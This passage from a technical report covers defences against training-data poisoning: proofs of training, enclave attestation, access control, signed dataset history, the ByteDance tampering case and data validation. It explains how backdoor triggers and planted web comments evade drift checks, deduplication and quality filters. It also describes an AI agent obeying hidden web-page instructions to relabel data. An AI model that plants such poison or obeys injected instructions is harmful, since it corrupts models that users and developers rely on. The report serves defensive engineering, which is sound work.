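Producing the proof is slow for the trainer because it has to account for every intermediate value in the computation and uses exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of 882 seconds for a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, using Kaizen, a 2024 system.

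Proving fine-tuning is more manageable if only small add-on matrices change and the rest of the model stays fixed. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved such steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds to compute commitments, the digests that fix the values in the proof. Verification took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the training step. At 249 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one GPU, not counting the commitments.

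Akgül and colleagues report that proving each step takes 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on the size of the add-on matrices, and that verifying a whole run takes 181 milliseconds on a laptop. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four days. Xia and colleagues list the size of the fine-tuned model as not reported, so these times cannot be compared with zkLoRA's. Rounding numbers to suit the proof raised perplexity by 2–3%, making the models slightly worse.

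Both systems are working prototypes for fine-tuning. For frontier-scale pretraining, only designs exist, such as a 2026 proposal by Peigné and colleagues, which Liu and Sharma describe as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. Proving only some steps would take less computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two services, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove randomly chosen parts of a run. This leaves them open to the same attack on a single unproved step.

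Some "proofs of training" do not show what data a model was trained on. Liang and colleagues use the term for a proof that a fixed set of weights reaches a certain score on text that an auditor chooses afterwards. They estimate that proving this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, based on the sum of measured times for the main operations. The time does not grow with the length of the training run, because the proof does not cover training. A backdoored model could easily pass, since the auditor does not know the trigger. Liang and colleagues caution against treating the result as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

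### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware could cover every step with much less overhead. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. When the program starts, the processor hashes its code and signs the digest with a key that the verifier can trace to the manufacturer.

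To cover the data as well, the training program would hash each record as it reads it. After training, the enclave would sign one statement containing the digests of the code, the records and the final weights. The museum would check the code digest against an approved version of the program and the records digest against its signed dataset. It would not need to see the contractor's checkpoints or repeat any training. But, as Xia and colleagues note, it would have to trust the manufacturer and the design of the enclave. A flaw in either could let the contractor sign false statements.

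Akgül and colleagues measured an overhead of 3–6% when they added an enclave to their system. The enclave protected the software that selects batches and prepares the proof, while the model's intermediate values and gradients stayed outside. The figure therefore does not indicate the overhead of protecting a whole training run, most of which takes place on GPUs.

They also argue that enclaves alone cannot settle disputes about which data a run used. This is true if the enclave attests only to code. A program that hashes its own inputs would settle such disputes for anyone who trusts the hardware, provided the entire computation stays inside the enclave. If the weights leave the enclave between steps, the contractor can change them while they are outside.

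### What a perfect proof would leave open

If proving every step of a pretraining run took little compute, a defender would know exactly which records the run had read, and in what order. An employee who added documents between storage and the GPU would invalidate the proof.

The defender would still have to inspect the declared program. A few lines of code in it could generate the trigger and gibberish used in the 250-document experiment during training, without reading any extra file. Liu and Sharma limit the program's size so that nobody can hide a dataset in it, but a few lines would fit within almost any limit. Their protocol also allows the trainer to keep the program secret from the verifier, who then can't look for such code.

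The starting weights need the same attention, because a proof of fine-tuning doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the model. Such a backdoor may survive even if every fine-tuning step is correct. Liu and Sharma give the verifier access to the starting weights but make no other claims about them, and nobody can reliably find a backdoor by inspecting the weights.

Even with a clean program and clean starting weights, the proof establishes which data the run used, but not whether that data is poisoned. The comment praising the chain oil would appear as an ordinary record that the run read correctly. A trainer could extend the proof to show that every record had passed a particular filter, which would prevent anyone from skipping the filter but would not make it better at recognising poison.

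## Access control, and why it and cryptographic evidence need each other

Cryptographic checks detect changes to training data after they happen. Access control is meant to prevent those changes by limiting which people and programs can add, alter or delete data.

Protecting data from poisoning is different from keeping it secret, because the permission that matters most for poisoning is permission to write. NSA's joint guidance advises organisations to classify data mainly by sensitivity and to set access controls for each class. A dataset copied from public web pages contains few secrets, so a team that followed this advice too literally might let any employee edit it. Encryption would not stop poisoned edits, because the storage system encrypts whatever an authorised account writes.

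### Who may write, and where

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its work requires. *Development-time threats*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of application engineers who need to work with real training data but don't need to change it. OWASP also recommends storing data in separate areas with restricted access, so that an intruder in a loosely protected area can't reach the data used for training.

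A simple version has three areas. The raw area holds whatever crawlers and contributors deliver, the reviewed area holds data that has passed the filters, and the released area holds the dataset versions that training programs may use.

| Identity | Raw area | Reviewed area | Released area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler or upload form | Add | None | None |
| Filtering job | Read | Add | None |
| Human reviewer | Read | Read, approve or reject | None |
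| Release job | None | Read | Add and sign |
| Training job | None | None | Read |

An intruder who takes over the crawler can add poisoned data to the raw area, but that data still has to get past the filters and the reviewer. An intruder who takes over the training job can't alter the stored data.

No identity in the table can overwrite or delete a file. Write-once storage enforces this by refusing any change to a file before a set date. In the strictest settings, even administrators can't make changes. Corrections are saved as new files, and the old ones remain available for comparison. Keeping the old files takes up more storage and makes it harder to delete personal data on request. Write-once storage also doesn't help if the training job loads whichever version is marked "latest", because an attacker can add a poisoned version and mark it "latest". The job should request a version by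 its digest instead.

Each pipeline job needs its own identity. If ten jobs share one account, an intruder in any of them has the permissions of all ten, and the log shows only that the shared account wrote a file, not which job did.

The restrictions also have to cover everything else that determines what the model learns from, including labels, filter scripts, the loader's list and the installed software. OWASP notes that data-processing libraries and the training framework run in the development environment, where a malicious component could reach the training data.

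Requiring a second person's approval prevents anyone from releasing their own data alone. The reviewer rarely has time to read everything, but someone who reads a random 2.5% of a dataset with 250 bad examples will see about six of them on average, and has only a 0.2% chance of seeing none. Recognising them is harder, since a reviewer would probably approve, for example, a correctly labelled photograph of a penguin with a yellow sticker.

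Changes to permissions should also need a second person's approval, because an administrator who can edit permissions alone can give themselves every permission in the table. Under this rule, a dishonest administrator needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to approve the change.

Audit logs record which account wrote which file and when, ideally with the file's digests before and after the change. OWASP suggests monitoring them for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours, which works for people but not for automated jobs that write at all hours. A better warning sign is a human account writing to an area where only jobs should write. The logs should be kept on a system where the people they cover can't edit them.

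### Contributors, user feedback and AI agents

Some people need to be able to add training data, either as part of their job or as users of a product that collects it. For preference data, annotators or users compare two answers from a model and mark the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones, so anyone who can mark answers has some influence over its behaviour. OWASP recommends restricting access to these datasets and to reward functions, the programs that score a model's answers during training.

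A limit on how much each contributor can add is useful only if it is very low. A limit of 1% allows 2,000 examples in a set of 200,000, and the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment needed only 50 to 90. Keeping everyone below 50 would take at least 4,082 contributors, and an attacker with two accounts could still supply 98 examples. Low limits are therefore practical for feedback from a product with very many users, provided that opening many accounts is hard. They don't work for a company with 40 annotators, because each annotator has to supply 5,000 examples.

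A small team can instead have several people judge the same item. If one annotator judges each pair of answers, a dishonest member of a team of 40 decides about 5,000 of 200,000 comparisons. If three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair and the majority wins, that person can decide only the pairs on which the other two disagree. Two dishonest annotators who work together will both be in the group of three with a probability of

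38/9,880 ≈ 0.4%,

which still gives them control of about 770 comparisons. Labelling costs three times as much, and honest annotators may disagree often enough to give a single attacker many chances to cast the deciding vote.

A model that keeps learning from its users is especially exposed to poisoning. OWASP notes that some of its training data is then in the system that serves the public, and needs protection there too. If user feedback goes to the raw area first and through the same review as other data, a stranger's input can't reach the model directly, though the model learns more slowly.

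In federated learning, many devices or organisations train on their own data and send only the resulting model updates to a central server. OWASP warns that this gives attackers more ways to poison the model, because some participants may be malicious. The central team never receives the training examples, so it can't review or hash them, but it can check who sent an update and limit how much any one participant affects the model.

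An AI agent that cleans, labels or writes training data needs write access too. Unlike most employees, it may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. Someone could publish a web page that tells any agent processing it to relabel certain examples, and an agent that obeyed would make the change with its own valid credentials. The agent should therefore have a separate identity, write only to the raw area, and have no signing key or permission to approve data. The log should record who started the agent and which documents it read, since the attacker may have written one of them.

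Approval by a second agent is a weaker check than approval by a second person. If both agents run on the same model, text that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

### The ByteDance intern case

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in one of the best-known cases of an insider interfering with model training. Its internal notice said he had tampered with code to disrupt a research project's model training because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to the South China Morning Post's report on the company's lawsuit. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company dated the tampering to June and July of that year, and that the intern repeatedly denied involvement.

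Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports that ByteDance said an intern's interference did not affect its online business, commercial projects or large models. The company also said that social media rumours, which put the damage at 8,000 GPUs and more than $10 million, were seriously exaggerated.

ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the larger damages claim and the demand for a public apology. In October 2026 an appeal was pending, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). That month he said in a podcast that he had stopped or stalled another intern's training jobs about five times over ten days. Former colleagues, three of them under their own names, responded that the disruption had affected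 two projects over four months.

Chinese media often call the case "poisoning", but ByteDance's reported statements describe tampering with code and do not mention planted training examples. The colleagues' account is closer to data poisoning. iFeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) relays their allegation that someone altered a shared copy of a text encoder, a pretrained model that turns captions into numbers for an image generator to learn from. They say training recovered after a researcher downloaded a fresh copy. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) instead describes changes to stored numbers that the encoder had already produced. Neither version has been proven.

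The colleagues also say they found altered data-loading code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, the standard training software, and that the machine's login records led them to the intern. According to iFeng, they allege that scripts replaced PyTorch files and then restored the old modification dates.

If that is right, a manifest of the training data would have matched the whole time, because the change was in the software that read the data. Comparing file dates would not have revealed the change, but a digest of the installed software would have revealed it. A digest of the encoder would have exposed an altered copy without weeks of debugging. Stricter permissions might have prevented the changes, since few people need to edit the software on another project's machine.

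### Six attackers, two controls

Suppose a company stores version 3 of the bird dataset with a signed manifest. Someone leaves the storage folder open to the public, and an outsider changes some labels. Correct permissions would have prevented this. Without them, the company depends on the digest check, which will stop the training run unless the outsider can also replace the reference digest. Neither control catches the change if the outsider made it through the open folder before anyone hashed the data.

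An employee authorized to edit the dataset can make the same change without breaking any access rule. If this employee has no signing key, the altered version will lack a valid signature and the training program will reject it. But if an automated job signs whatever is in the folder every night, anyone who can write to the folder before the job runs can get poisoned data signed without access to the key. To prevent this, the job should sign only files whose digests appear in an approved change.

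If the employee can both write and sign, they can alter the labels, compute a new manifest and sign it, and every check will pass. The company has to prevent this. It can require two signatures on each version, one from the author of the change and one from a reviewer, and have the training program refuse any version without both. The signature check then enforces the two-person rule even if someone gets around the storage permissions. The rule does not help if the two people collude or the reviewer signs without checking the change.

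A thief who steals the signing key can sign a poisoned version 3 that passes the signature check, but without write access to the storage, the thief can't put it where the company's training program will read it. The thief can still upload the forged copy to a hub, where users who check only the signature will accept it. If those users also require an entry in a transparency log, the thief has to log the forgery, and the company may notice an entry it didn't make.

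These two cases are the clearest reason to use both controls, because signatures stop only the employee and write permissions stop only the thief. An attacker acting alone needs both signing and write access to succeed, so it is worth making sure that no single password or computer provides both.

Neither access control nor cryptographic evidence stops an approved annotator from submitting poisoned examples. The annotator has permission to add examples, and the signed record will correctly show that they did so. Limiting how much each annotator can submit and assigning the same items to several annotators can reduce the number of bad examples, but only a test of the content can identify them before training.

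In the last case, someone changes a file after a program has checked it but before training starts. The same gap exists when the program checks the main storage but trains from a copy on a local disk. One remedy is to make the checked copy read-only until training ends. Another is to hash the same bytes that go into each batch, as Sentry does. But if an attacker can alter the loading code, as the colleagues allege in the ByteDance case, the code can pass the correct bytes to the hash function and different ones to the model.

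| Attacker | What access control prevents | What cryptographic evidence detects | What passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who alters a stored file | The change, if permissions are set correctly | The changed digest | Changes made before the first digest |
| Insider who can write but not sign | Changes outside the insider's own area | The missing or invalid signature | Data that a job signs without checking for approval |
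| Insider who can write and sign | Nothing, unless a release needs a second person | Nothing before training; later, whose key signed | Any poison the insider adds |
| Thief with a signing key but no write access | Placing the forged version in the company's storage | An unexpected log entry, if someone is watching | A forged copy on another site, for users who check only the signature |
| Approved annotator who submits poison | Submissions above the limit | Nothing before training; later, which account submitted them | Poison within the limit |
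| Someone who changes data between check and loading | The change, if the checked copy is read-only | The change, if the program hashes what it loads | Changes made by altered loading code |

### Tracing 250 bad examples

Signed history also helps after an attack succeeds. Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on 200,000 examples, and a tester notices that the model promises a full refund whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. A search for the phrase finds 250 examples in the current dataset, version 14.

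The company has kept a signed entry for every batch added, with the digests of the examples, the account that submitted them and the account that approved them. It also has a signed manifest for each dataset version, and an attestation for each training run that records the dataset version and the starting weights. Together, these records give the following history.

| Version | Examples in total | Known bad examples | Examples from account 17 | Model trained on it |
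|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 180,000 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 12 | 188,000 | 100 | 1,200 | B |
| 13 | 195,000 | 250 | 2,500 | C |
| 14 | 200,000 | 250 | 3,000 | D |

To find the source, an engineer hashes the 250 examples and looks up their digests in the manifests. One hundred of them first appear in version 12 and the rest in version 13, and every matching batch entry names account 17. The engineer then lists the other 2,750 examples the account submitted. None contains the odd phrase, but some could contain a different trigger that nobody has noticed.

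The safest course is to remove all 3,000, which is only 1.5% of the dataset. If the company wants to keep the good ones, a reviewer could check them all in 50 hours, at a minute per example. Reading the whole dataset at that speed would take more than 3,300 hours.

The signatures identify an account, but not necessarily the person who used it. Login records may show that someone used the annotator's password from an unfamiliar computer, in which case the company should look for other accounts used from that computer. It should also check the reviewer's other approvals, since that person let 250 bad examples through.

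The training attestations show which models need retraining. Model A was trained before account 17 contributed anything, so the company can put it back into service while retraining the others. Model B learned from only 100 of the bad examples, but that is more than the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor needed, so the company has to retrain it along with C and D.

Other models may have inherited the behaviour. Perhaps another team made model E by training B further on its own clean data, and model F was trained on answers generated by D. None of the 250 digests will appear in the manifests for E's or F's data. But E's attestation lists B as its starting point, and the attestation for F's dataset lists D as its source, so the engineer can find both models.

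To recover, the company removes account 17's examples from version 14, has two people sign the remaining 197,000 as version 15, and retrains the affected models from starting weights that predate version 12. It could instead train the existing models further on clean examples. In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, that brought the success of a known backdoor close to zero, but the company couldn't test for a second trigger it doesn't know about. Retraining is practical for fine-tuning, but after poisoned pretraining it could take a large developer months of work.

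Without any history, the company could delete the 250 examples but would not know who had submitted them. The other 2,750 examples would stay in the dataset, and the company would have to suspect all four models and everything derived from them. If it had signed versions but no attestations for its training runs, it would know that versions 12 to 14 were bad but not which models had used them.

An unsigned log would probably also point to account 17. But anyone able to edit the log could have put a colleague's account there, so an accused annotator could reasonably dispute the evidence. Similarly, Git, the standard version-control tool for software, links versions by their digests but lets anyone put any author's name on an unsigned change.

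If a pipeline step had reworded the examples or changed their format, a search by digest would miss them. The engineer would then need the step's attestation, and preferably a record of which output came from which input, to trace them back to account 17.

### What official bodies ask for

NSA's joint guidance of May 2025 recommends that, before ingesting a dataset, an organisation check as far as possible that it is free of malicious or inaccurate material, and not store anything suspicious. The organisation should then sign the dataset at ingestion. Because the check comes first, the signature records that the organisation examined the data and accepted it, whereas a signature made on arrival would record only what the supplier sent.

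The organisation should then verify the database's certificate each time a training run accesses it. If the check fails, the guidance says to abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. This is the right default, but it lets anyone who can corrupt one record stop a run, so a team needs a verified copy to restart from.

The guidance on data crawled from the web is stricter than most current practice. It recommends that organisations without the resources to check such data avoid using it until some trust infrastructure exists. Taken literally, this would stop many small developers from training on web text.

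The guidance also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision. This makes changes traceable, but the same person can still make a change and vouch for it. OWASP goes further by recommending separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying preference data, reward functions and the settings of AI agents. The reasoning applies equally to other training data.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It treats control of the training data, the labels, the model and the source code as separate capabilities, so a team can use it to check whether its permissions cover more than the data files. The tampering that ByteDance described would count as control of source code, which a policy written only for datasets would not cover.

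None of these three documents is binding in itself, but Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will be. The European Commission's *Article 15* summarises the requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems protect them against cyber-attacks, including data poisoning. The measures have to suit the risks and circumstances and, where appropriate, should cover preventing, detecting and responding to attacks. The article does not prescribe hashes, signatures or any particular access rules.

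These obligations do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 for many high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. For systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028.

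It is somewhat unclear whether Article 15 covers insiders. Its general requirement concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, which doesn't obviously describe an approved annotator or an employee with write access. Its sentence on data poisoning, however, doesn't specify who the attacker is. A provider would be unwise to rely on a reading that excludes insiders, since permissions and signatures are least able to stop attackers with legitimate access.

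## Checking incoming data against rules and expected distributions

Data validation is the main control against poisoned data that arrives by a permitted route, such as an approved annotator's submissions or a comment that a crawler collects, because it is the only one of the three controls that examines content. Its protection is limited, since rules and simple statistics catch careless attackers much more reliably than careful ones.

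Validation should come before signing, as NSA's guidance recommends, so that the signature covers only data that has passed. The validation program should hash the same bytes it checks, so that no one can alter the data unnoticed between the check and the signature. An attestation can record which version of the rules the program applied. If the team later adds a rule against a new kind of attack, it can use this record to find dataset versions that were never checked against that rule and recheck them.

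### Format, schema and allowed values

A schema lists the fields each record must have, the type of each field and the values it may take. For the bird dataset, the schema could require a readable image file, a label from a list of 200 species and a contributor on the approved list.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for such checks. Google used it on petabytes of production data a day, according to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. The system computes statistics on an existing dataset and proposes a schema, which engineers then correct. When a later batch contains an unknown value, the system reports it, and an engineer decides whether the data is wrong or the schema needs updating. This saves a lot of work, but if the first dataset already contains poison, the proposed schema will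 probably allow it. Anyone who can edit the schema can also let poison through, so the two-person rule should cover schema changes too.

Deequ, a free library from Amazon, lets engineers write "unit tests" for data, modelled on the tests programmers write for each part of a program. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of viewing logs from a video service. Every record needs a customer number and a title, each viewing must start before it ends, and the priority must be "hi" or "lo". The logs must not contain more different titles than the service offers. For each group of rules, the team chooses whether a failure produces a warning or an error.

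Such rules block some attacks. For instance, a schema that limits which characters a text field may contain can block a trigger made of invisible characters. But a permitted value can still be false. Schelter and colleagues give the example of a red product with "blue" in its colour field. The value passes a check against a list of colours, whereas "XL" would fail. Similarly, a photograph of a robin labelled "penguin" passes a check against a list of permitted labels that includes "penguin".

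### Source rules and quotas

The pipeline can also reject data based on its source. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a language model whose developers block known malicious domains when they process Common Crawl. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a multilingual model reviewed the 300 most frequent domains in each language and removed unsafe sites and poor machine translations. They also removed sources with more than four subdomains, because these typically contain spam. However, a blocklist only covers sources already known to be bad, and a review of the most frequent domains will miss a small site that supplies 250 pages.

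A quota also limits unknown sources by capping the number of examples the pipeline accepts from each. With a cap of q, an attacker who needs n poisoned examples needs at least n/q sources. For 250 examples and a cap of 20, that is 13 domains, which would cost very little. As with limits on user accounts, a quota works better if it counts something that is hard to acquire in bulk, such as domains with several years of crawl history. New sources could start with a very low cap.

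Domain quotas fail against the chain-oil comment, because an attacker who leaves one comment on each of 250 blogs uses only one page of each blog's quota. The quota should apply to the person writing the comments, but the pipeline can't identify that person.

Domain quotas can also remove much good text, because a few large publishers and blog hosts may supply much of a corpus. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web pages, media sites supply 41% of the tokens and blogs another 43.7%. A team could exempt established publishers, but a blog host is harder to classify because one domain may host thousands of unrelated writers.

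### Exact and near-duplicate removal

Teams remove duplicates mainly for reasons unrelated to security. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models trained on deduplicated text reproduce memorised passages ten times less often and need fewer training steps. Removing duplicates also limits an attacker who submits the same example many times.

To remove exact copies, a program hashes every document and keeps one document per digest. Changing a single character defeats this, so most pipelines also look for near-duplicates, usually with a method called MinHash. The program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of a few words. The similarity of documents A and B is

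J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of different sequences that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in either. Computing this for every pair in a large corpus would take far too long. Instead, the program hashes all the sequences in a document and keeps only the lowest result. Two documents have the same lowest result with probability J. The program repeats this with, say, 112 hash functions, arranges the results in 14 groups of eight, and compares two documents further only if at least one whole group matches. The chance of that is

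1 − (1 − J^8)^14,

which is 77% when J is 0.75, but only about 0.1% when J is 0.3.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which introduced the Dolma 3 corpus, describes a pipeline that removes exact copies, then near-duplicates, then passages that recur across documents. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks each MinHash match by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. If the two are similar enough, it removes the lower-ranked document, where rank depends partly on source. This could help against poisoning. If someone republishes an encyclopedia article with one altered fact, the pipeline will keep the original, provided the encyclopedia ranks higher.

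Some pipelines keep more than one file from each group of near-duplicates. The one in *UltraData-Code* (2026) keeps about half, so about 125 of 250 near-identical poisoned files would remain.

An attacker can also write poison that repeats very little text. In the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, two poisoned documents had little in common except the trigger. A comment planted on many pages is also hard to find this way. Two 600-word pages each contain 596 five-word sequences. If the pages have only a 40-word comment in common, they share 36 of those sequences, so J is 36/1,156, or about 3%. This may explain why Graf and colleagues found that a deduplication filter did not affect whether their planted comments survived. A search for repeated passages might find the comment if it is long enough, but the attacker can have a language model reword it for each page.

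### Agreement between annotators

When several annotators label the same items, the pipeline can examine their disagreements as well as take the majority vote. Suppose an annotator who usually agrees with colleagues on 92% of 5,000 photographs deliberately mislabels 50. Their agreement rate will still be about 91%, and honest annotators easily differ by more than one percentage point. But if all 50 disputed photographs contain a yellow sticker, a reviewer who looks at them together may well notice.

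Deequ automates a version of this check by testing how well a model predicts one column from others. In the video example, the model must predict a customer's country from the postcode and city with 99% precision. A team could similarly train a model on trusted photographs to predict the labels of new ones. Among a million photographs, 250 wrong labels would lower the model's score by only about 0.025 percentage points, so the team should inspect individual mismatches as well as the score.

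Neither comparison detects clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct.

### Comparing a batch with a reference set

The next check compares the whole batch with data the team already trusts. TensorFlow Data Validation, the open-source version of Google's system, compares successive versions of the training data and reports any change beyond limits that engineers write into the schema, as TensorFlow (2018) explains. For categories such as labels or topics, the library can measure the largest difference in share,

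D = max |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i is the share of category i in the reference data and q_i its share in the new data. The result is easy to interpret. With a threshold of 0.01, the program raises an alarm if any category's share moves by more than one percentage point.

For numbers such as document length, the library sorts the values into ranges and can compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i), with m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2.

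The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. It combines the changes in all the ranges, so it can reveal many small shifts that the largest single difference would miss. Choosing a threshold is harder, because few people know intuitively what a divergence of 0.02 means.

AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends continuous monitoring for such shifts as an early warning of tampering. To see how much poison this can catch, take a batch of a million examples in which one topic has a share p of 2%. The attacker adds m = 250 poisoned examples, all on that topic. Its share rises from 2% to 20,250/1,000,250, or about 2.0245%. In general, the increase is

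m(1 − p)/(N + m),

where N is the number of clean examples. This is always less than m/N, which here is 0.00025.

The table compares the effect of the 250 examples with some plausible alarm thresholds, assuming that the batch size normally has a standard deviation of 20,000. The size threshold comes from the Deequ example, in which the program issues a warning at three standard deviations from the previous mean and an error at four.

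| Check | Effect of 250 poisoned examples | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.0125 standard deviations | 3 standard deviations |
| Largest difference in topic share | 0.000245 | 0.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of topics | 0.0000006 | 0.01 |
| Examples from one source, if all 250 share it | 250 | 100 |

Only the quota catches the attack, and only if the attacker uses too few sources to stay under it. A cap of 100 would still leave 100 poisoned examples, which were too few for the attack to succeed at any model size in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. A fine-tuning attack could succeed with fewer, so a fine-tuning pipeline should hold back everything from a source that exceeds its quota.

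Lowering the drift threshold to catch the attack would cause frequent false alarms. The share of this topic differs by chance between two clean batches sampled randomly from the same source, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.0002. A threshold of 0.000245 would therefore flag about one clean batch in five for this topic alone. At the usual threshold of 0.01, the attacker could add about 10,000 examples without setting off the alarm.

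Rare categories are easier to protect. If a species normally has 20 photographs in a batch and now has 270, its share of the batch has still changed by less than 0.00025, but its count is more than 13 times as high. Comparing each category's count with its own history would reveal the increase with almost no extra computation.

### Poison that shifts the baseline

NSA's joint guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb for interpreting alarms, that gradual changes in a system's input data or accuracy are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack.

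The rule is unreliable because honest changes can also be abrupt. In one of the guidance's own examples of drift, an upstream system switches from miles to kilometres, which changes every value at once. An attacker who knows that the defender looks for sudden changes can also make slow ones.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) demonstrated a slow attack they called Boiling Frog. It targets a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like on a large computer network so that it can flag denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns behind most of the variation in the data, and flags traffic that doesn't fit them. The attacker controls one entry point and sends junk traffic along the route of the planned flood. As the detector learns from this traffic, it comes to treat large swings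 along that route as normal.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) test a PCA-based anomaly detector on data from Abilene, a US research network. After training on clean data, the detector missed 4% of traffic floods. When the attacker poisoned a single week of training data, increasing traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, the detector missed 24%. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% from week to week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks.

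Each week, the defender in the slow attack removed all the traffic that the previous week's detector had flagged, then retrained the detector on the rest. This didn't prevent the attack because the junk traffic got only slightly heavier each week, so most of it went unflagged and became part of the next baseline.

A drift check on training data has the same weakness as the traffic detector in these experiments if it compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose the check raises an alarm when a topic's share changes by more than one percentage point, and someone promoting a product adds enough text to raise a topic's share by 0.8 points in every monthly release. After six months, the topic has grown from 2% to 6.8% without triggering an alarm. A second comparison, with a fixed and signed reference set, would raise an alarm in the second month, when the total change reached 1.6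 points.

Legitimate changes accumulate too, so the team has to update the reference set periodically. Before each update, they should inspect what has changed since the last one, or any slow poisoning will become part of the new baseline. The rule of thumb can help a team decide which alarm to investigate first, but they should not dismiss an alarm just because the change was gradual.

### What language-model pipelines filter

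Developers of open language models filter web text mainly to improve its quality, and any protection against poisoning is a side effect. Graf and colleagues tested the Dolma 3 filters, which start with simple rules about length, repetition and the proportion of symbols. A language classifier then keeps pages that it rates as more than 65% likely to be English, and another rule requires at least two very common words such as "the". Finally, a classifier scores each page's quality, with a different threshold for each topic.

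Of the pages whose planted comments had survived text extraction, 28.8% passed the first set of rules. The language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left, which gives the 5.5% mentioned earlier. That low pass rate overstates the protection the filters provide, because pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

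Filters work much better on text that looks unnatural. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier on their poisoned examples, which they had not tried to disguise, and it rated all of them as low quality. The classifier would probably also reject many of the gibberish documents in the 250-document experiment, which Souly and colleagues put straight into the training data. Graf and colleagues found that having another model rewrite the text similarly removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

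Poisoned examples are harder to filter out when they are fluent and relevant. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. The filters included anomaly scores and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and even the best missed more than half.

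Developers may filter training data less in the future. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), an English filter alone kept 28.2% of the tokens in a web collection. With enough training, models trained on the whole collection caught up with those trained on filtered versions, and larger models caught up earlier. If developers of large models loosen their filters for this reason, they will also lose some accidental protection against crude poisoning attacks.

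### Quarantine and the cost of rejecting good data

A pipeline can quarantine doubtful examples that fail a check instead of deleting them. They stay in a separate storage area, which training jobs can't read, until a person decides what to do with them. The UltraData-Code pipeline has a similar intermediate step for quality control, marking unsuitable records as deleted before physically removing them, about 472 million in all. NSA's guidance advises against storing suspicious data, but deleting it immediately also destroys evidence that could help trace the attacker.

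Human review quickly becomes time-consuming because nearly all flagged examples are harmless. If a check flagged half of the 250 poisoned examples in a batch of a million, but also 1% of the clean ones, reviewers would have to read about 10,100 examples to find 125 poisoned ones. At a minute each, this would take almost 170 hours. Sorting the queue by source and by failed check makes the work faster, and a reviewer who sees 40 similar examples from one account is more likely to notice a pattern. If nobody has time to review an example, it should stay out of the training data.

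Rejecting too much data also does harm, especially when the rejected data is rare but valid. A new species, a regional dialect or an unusual medical case looks abnormal to a program because the reference set contains few examples like it. *FLUX* (2026) describes the balance between keeping tokens and improving quality as the main challenge with rule-based filters. Each wrongly rejected document is a greater loss for languages with little text online. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports that the initial language filter for a small Hindi model accepts documents at a confidence of 0.69, to avoid discarding scarce Hindi text too early.

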